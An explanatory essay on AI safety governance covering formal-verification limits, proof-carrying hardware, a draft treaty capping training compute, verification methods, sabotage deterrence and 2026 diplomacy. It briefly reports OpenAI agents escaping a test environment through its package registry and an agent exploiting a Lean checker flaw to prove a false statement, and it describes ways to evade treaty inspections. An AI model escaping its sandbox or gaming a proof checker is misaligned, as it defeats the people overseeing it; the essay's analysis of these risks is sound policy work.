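*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why AI has been more immediately useful to mathematicians and attackers than to defenders. (In the title, Π₁ means a claim about every case, and Σ₁ means a claim that at least one case exists.) A mathematician needs one proof and an attacker needs one weakness, so an AI can help either of them by making thousands of guesses and keeping whatever works. A defender needs to know that no weakness exists, which thousands of failed attacks don't establish. AI can also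 search for a proof of safety, but the search succeeds only if the system is safe and has a proof within reach. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing systems with a proof in mind from the start, which is close to Russell's advice to make safe AI instead of making AI safe.

The checker can contain mistakes too. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw in its core that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later fixed three more. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a false statement. A mathematician can install the corrected version and check the proof again. If the flaw were in the circuits of a million chips, anyone who knew about it could make those chips accept a dangerous program, and the manufacturer might have to replace them. A smaller checker would help. A second, independently written checker would also help, because a false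 proof would have to pass both.

### The gap between a proof and the world

Andrew Dickson made a broader criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He pointed out that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only if the symbols describe the world accurately. He argued that the worst threats from AI involve physical systems far too complex to describe in the necessary detail.

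Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine would need proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless. That proof would require a mathematical description of how the sequence might affect every human body, including those of people with unusual genes or weak immune systems, and biologists don't have one. The machine could still check that an order didn't match any known dangerous sequence, but it would then only be checking a list of known threats, as ordinary security software does.

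Even inside a computer, hardware can violate the assumptions behind a proof. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip could change data stored in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program proved never to write outside its own memory could still change data there, because the proof assumed that reading one part of the memory did not change the rest.

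OpenAI's test environment in July had a similar weakness. Kang and Kim say that the agents escaped through its package registry, the service they could download software from and the only part with limited internet access. The environment was tested on the assumption that the registry would only fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests elsewhere. A security proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

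Supporters of formal methods have a partial reply. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and many others, calls for a model of the world alongside the safety specification and the checker. The model can include uncertainty, and the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Engineers already work this way when they design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect.

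The reply is convincing where people understand the system well enough to set a cautious limit. They can do that for the amount of data that leaves a building through one cable, but not yet for the effect of a persuasive chatbot on a hundred million users. A precise-looking probability from a poor model could be worse than no number. Dickson's criticism is therefore strong against proving that AI is safe for the world, but much weaker against proving that a particular barrier around it will hold.

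### Who decides what a computer may run

Hardware that runs only software proved safe would also prevent its owner from running their own unproved programs. Campaigners for software freedom have already objected to a milder version of this idea. In 2002 Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, used the term "treacherous computing" for computers that enforce other people's rules on their owners. In 2011 the writer Cory Doctorow warned that governments and companies would keep demanding computers that could run every program except the ones they disliked. He said this would mean building computers that disobey their owners and spy on them.

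Russell's use of proof-carrying code makes their objection stronger, because it reverses Necula's design. In Necula's design, the receiver of a program wrote the safety policy to protect its own computer. It had no reason to cheat, and switching off the checker would mainly endanger itself. Russell needs a policy that protects everyone else from the computer's owner. The owner may want to run the dangerous program, so the manufacturer has to make the checker impossible to remove and the policy impossible for the owner to change. A proof removes the need for an authority to approve each program, but whoever writes the policy still has great power. For example, a government could add a rule against encrypted messages as easily as one against self-copying AI.

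The burden on most people might be small if the policy were simple. Programmers' ordinary tools could produce the proofs automatically, as the Java tool did in 2000, so a student writing a ten-line program might never notice. Old software would be a bigger burden because it would have no proofs.

Many programs, including most Python programs, run inside another program called an interpreter. If the chip checks only the interpreter, its owner can still run any model inside the interpreter without proving the model safe, though perhaps slowly. The interpreter would therefore have to require a proof for every program it runs. So would any other software flexible enough to imitate a computer, including some spreadsheets. A strict policy would affect much more of ordinary computing than a rule about AI first seems to.

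Governments could limit the intrusion by putting checkers only in powerful AI chips. When Tegmark and Omohundro discuss regulation, they mostly mean such hardware, which few people own. But a stolen model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and the number needed to run it keeps falling as methods improve. If a dangerous model could one day run on a good laptop, governments would have to choose between putting checkers in laptops and letting the outlaws Russell worries about run the model.

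## An international agreement to halt or limit development

Even if a government licenses every AI company on its territory, it can exempt itself, and it has little power over developers in other countries. An international agreement could address both problems. Researchers have drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide, and have worked out how countries could check each other's compliance. Checking large data centres looks feasible, although most of the technical tools aren't ready. But neither the United States nor China has proposed anything like this treaty, and if either refused to comply, other countries could respond only with pressure or force.

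### Caps on training and on loose chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. Four researchers wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version in 2026 at a conference of the association that Stuart Russell heads.

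The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring. It could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The treaty caps the computing used in training and the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities. The chip limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.

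The two kinds of cap work together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% use, 16 of them perform 16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dividing each training cap by that rate gives the time these chips would need to reach it. The researchers' timings are shorter because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

| Training compute | Rule above this level | Time for 16 H100s at 40% use | Time at the researchers' rate |
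|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve the run first | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ operations | No further training of an existing model | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | No training of a new model | 5 years | 2 years |

The cap on new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a 500th of the largest known training run. Repeating that run on 16 H100s would take about 2,500 years. People could keep using existing models.

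The cap on further training is easier to break. A developer with sixteen chips hidden from inspectors could exceed it within six months, and someone who wanted a dangerous model would probably rather improve an existing one than train a new one. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and anyone could download many of them.

A cheater could also divide the work among fifty groups of 16 chips, which together would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices and could reach 10²⁴ operations in 36 days. This would be illegal because the treaty treats chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the groups were connected.

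### Inspectors and a veto

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Even a broken chip would count until inspectors oversaw its destruction. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

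A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to disclose its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began, and the technical body could pause it if the model behaved worryingly. Nuclear plants also need prior approval from the NRC, but these training runs would need it from two rival governments.

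The treaty provides for "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must first unanimously approve an inspection, and its founding members are the two countries most able to build superintelligence, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, handles the problem better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A veto under the AI treaty would at least look suspicious, and the United States and China would keep gathering their own intelligence on each other.

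### Limits on research

A cap on computing weakens as training methods improve, so the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues assume that the efficiency of these methods triples each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the assumed rate.

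Members would prohibit or closely monitor research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities. Officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

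The treaty's limits on research would be harder to enforce than its caps on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI. They would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, because they would stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy is constitutional.

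### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways ("layers") for countries to check compliance with a rule on AI development. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has been running | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably get around them |
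| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Needs development, though engineers could add some versions to existing chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work doesn't account for | Needs development, as well as small computing clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Ready to set up |
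| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret purchases and private communications | Already in use |

Several layers help because a violator has to get past all of them. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation. The three that rely on people would together catch about 66% of violations, and all six would catch about 88%. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, since a government that kept a project secret from potential whistleblowers would also prepare its staff for interviews.

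On-site inspections could make up for some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras. Inspectors could also limit the cables between groups of chips. An answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes, while chips training a large model together may have to exchange terabytes. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could therefore serve users but would be of little use in a large training run.

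Scher and Thiergart think this is possible with minor changes to existing technology, but they also say most of the methods they studied need years of research. One exception is a version of the extra processor described in the section on chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years.

None of this work fully supports a limit as low as 16 chips. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. According to the treaty's own commentary, sites with 10,000 chips would probably be fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 would be, and sites with fewer than 100 would probably be hard to find.

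### A secret training run

Suppose a member country has declared a data centre with 50,000 H100s that may only run existing models for customers. Its government secretly uses 5,000 of them to train a new model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, the training takes 58 days.

If every chip kept a log that nobody could alter, inspectors would see the training almost at once. Taps on the cables would also reveal it, because the 5,000 chips would exchange far more data than their declared work required.

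If the government reported the 5,000 chips as idle, power meters would reveal the false report, because the chips would draw several megawatts more than idle ones. If it reported them as serving customers, their power use might look normal. Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the reported jobs on a trusted cluster. If 10% of the reports were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 50 reruns would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one.

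The government could avoid all these checks by using 5,000 unregistered chips in a secret building, because logs, taps and sensors only help at sites that inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies might find the building, but the treaty's commentary suggests they can probably locate only data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s.

The best hope might then be a whistleblower. If 60 people knew about the project and each had an independent 2% chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one would report it is 70%. If only 10 people knew, it is 18%. The treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum to improve these odds.

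The verification layers that are ready now are also the ones that could reveal a hidden site. The more precise technical layers would mainly force a violator to hide its chips. That is still useful, because hiding thousands of chips means smuggling them out of a supply chain that inspectors watch.

### Why uranium is easier to inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does similar work at more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

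Nuclear material is radioactive and leaves traces, which helps nuclear inspectors. They can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium long after someone has moved the equipment. A chip used to train a forbidden model last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, so AI inspectors have to watch the computing as it happens or find a reliable record of it. A trained model is also easier to hide than enriched uranium, because a government can send it abroad electronically before the inspectors arrive.

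The supply chain for advanced AI is easier to inspect than the one for nuclear weapons. Many countries have uranium ore, but only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and each chip can have a serial number. This helps inspectors count the chips, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder.

Nuclear inspection has also failed, as when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their 1963 test ban, partly because these were hard to detect. An AI treaty could likewise start with the largest data centres and extend to smaller ones as inspection improved, though countries might use the delay to hide chips.

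### A state that refuses

Inspectors can only report a violation, so other countries have to make the violator stop. The treaty starts with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These measures have a mixed record against nuclear programmes. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb in 2006. Sanctions would be weaker still against the United States or China, since each has a veto in both the Security Council and the treaty's Executive Council.

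Members would also stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This could give most countries a strong reason to join, because they can't make the chips themselves. But the ban would take years to weaken a country that already had a large stock of chips, and China is developing its own supply chain.

A state that broke the agreement openly might not need years. If it expelled the inspectors from a single data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could exceed the cap on training compute for new models in about seven hours and match the largest known training run in 145 days. The treaty requires a country that leaves to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a country leaving in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply.

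The treaty lets any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The attacker has to explain its purpose publicly, limit the damage and stop when the danger is over. Other members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, and the Council reviews it afterwards. But a country outside the treaty has made no such promise, and might treat an attack on its data centres like any other attack.

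### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They think a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, and would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. A rival that expected this would have little reason to start.

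"Superintelligence Strategy" describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which a state would sabotage a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying, and could then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the site.

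Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because, they say, armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and each side would continue in secret for fear that the other was doing the same. In their view, a treaty without verification is "toothless", and states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. The inspections and Protective Actions in the draft treaty are intended to meet the last two objections.

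Relying on sabotage also has serious problems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI projects might become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. States could then stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this worry by arguing that nobody can fully protect a giant data centre. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. But this shows only that an attack would remain possible, and attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

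Secret sabotage also makes a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. But if the victim blames a poor result on bad luck, it will try again. It might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before the superintelligence exists, and its evidence may consist of a large data centre and some intercepted messages. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but striking earlier risks bombing a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

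Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on which actions would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them. They see the standoff as temporary and expect it to push states towards verification. The threat of sabotage may therefore be more useful for persuading states to accept inspections than for replacing them.

### Doubts among AI researchers

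*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were split on whether governments should set red lines for it.

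Even some supporters thought red lines would be hard to write. A researcher at a non-profit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations, for example, is precise but measures computation instead of danger.

Others doubted that anyone could check compliance, a task one frontier company researcher called "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or too late to achieve anything.

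Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far AI has automated AI research. These reports would be especially useful if companies keep their best systems for internal use, as 17 of the 25 expected. Reports alone don't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous project, but a country can require them without waiting for others. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency.

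The study is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how many share each worry. Field and colleagues did not choose the sample at random, and only about one in seven of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews also took place before the accidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Surveillance and cheating

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that gathers AI chips into monitored sites and tracks researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow and sharing control among several countries.

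This reply is fairly convincing for large data centres. Baker and colleagues would monitor only large-scale computing, with devices that don't reveal a company's code or data. An inspector who watches 50,000 chips in a warehouse learns little about ordinary citizens. Tracking researchers is more troubling, because it interferes with what people may study, publish and discuss. If research continued despite the ban, dangerous training might eventually be possible on consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable.

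Another common objection is that a halt rewards whoever cheats. Scher and colleagues agree that a one-sided halt would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They propose verifying that everyone has stopped, and add that a cheat who built an uncontrollable superintelligence would die with everyone else.

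That last argument works only on leaders who believe it. A government that expected to control superintelligence would also expect to gain enormously from building it. The low caps on computing offer more practical protection, because anyone who secretly trained a new model with ten times the permitted amount would still use only one-fiftieth as much as the largest known training run.

The plan is weaker against cheats who start with an existing model. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to control training because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is less plausible now, because a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might also find better training methods. The treaty would let people keep using such a model. To prevent this kind of research, inspectors would have to monitor what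 models were being used for, which the researchers say would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

### Where diplomacy stands

On 30 November 2026, the same day that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the industry, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

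- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham hopes the group's members will sign the compact that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

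The four aims don't include a cap on training or the power to stop a developer. Independent checks could develop into real inspections, but the G20 has no inspectors or courts. It also works by consensus, so any member can block a stricter text.

The United States might well do so. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that month. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would leave AI regulation where it was, while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Xi's phrase is closer to Burnham's position, but it doesn't commit China to inspections or to any limit on its developers.

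The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue's name refers to AI in general (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A treaty banning superintelligence would need a much narrower definition.

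Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The two leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

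A direct line between governments for reporting AI incidents could still help, because an AI that escapes in one country can attack computers in another, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.
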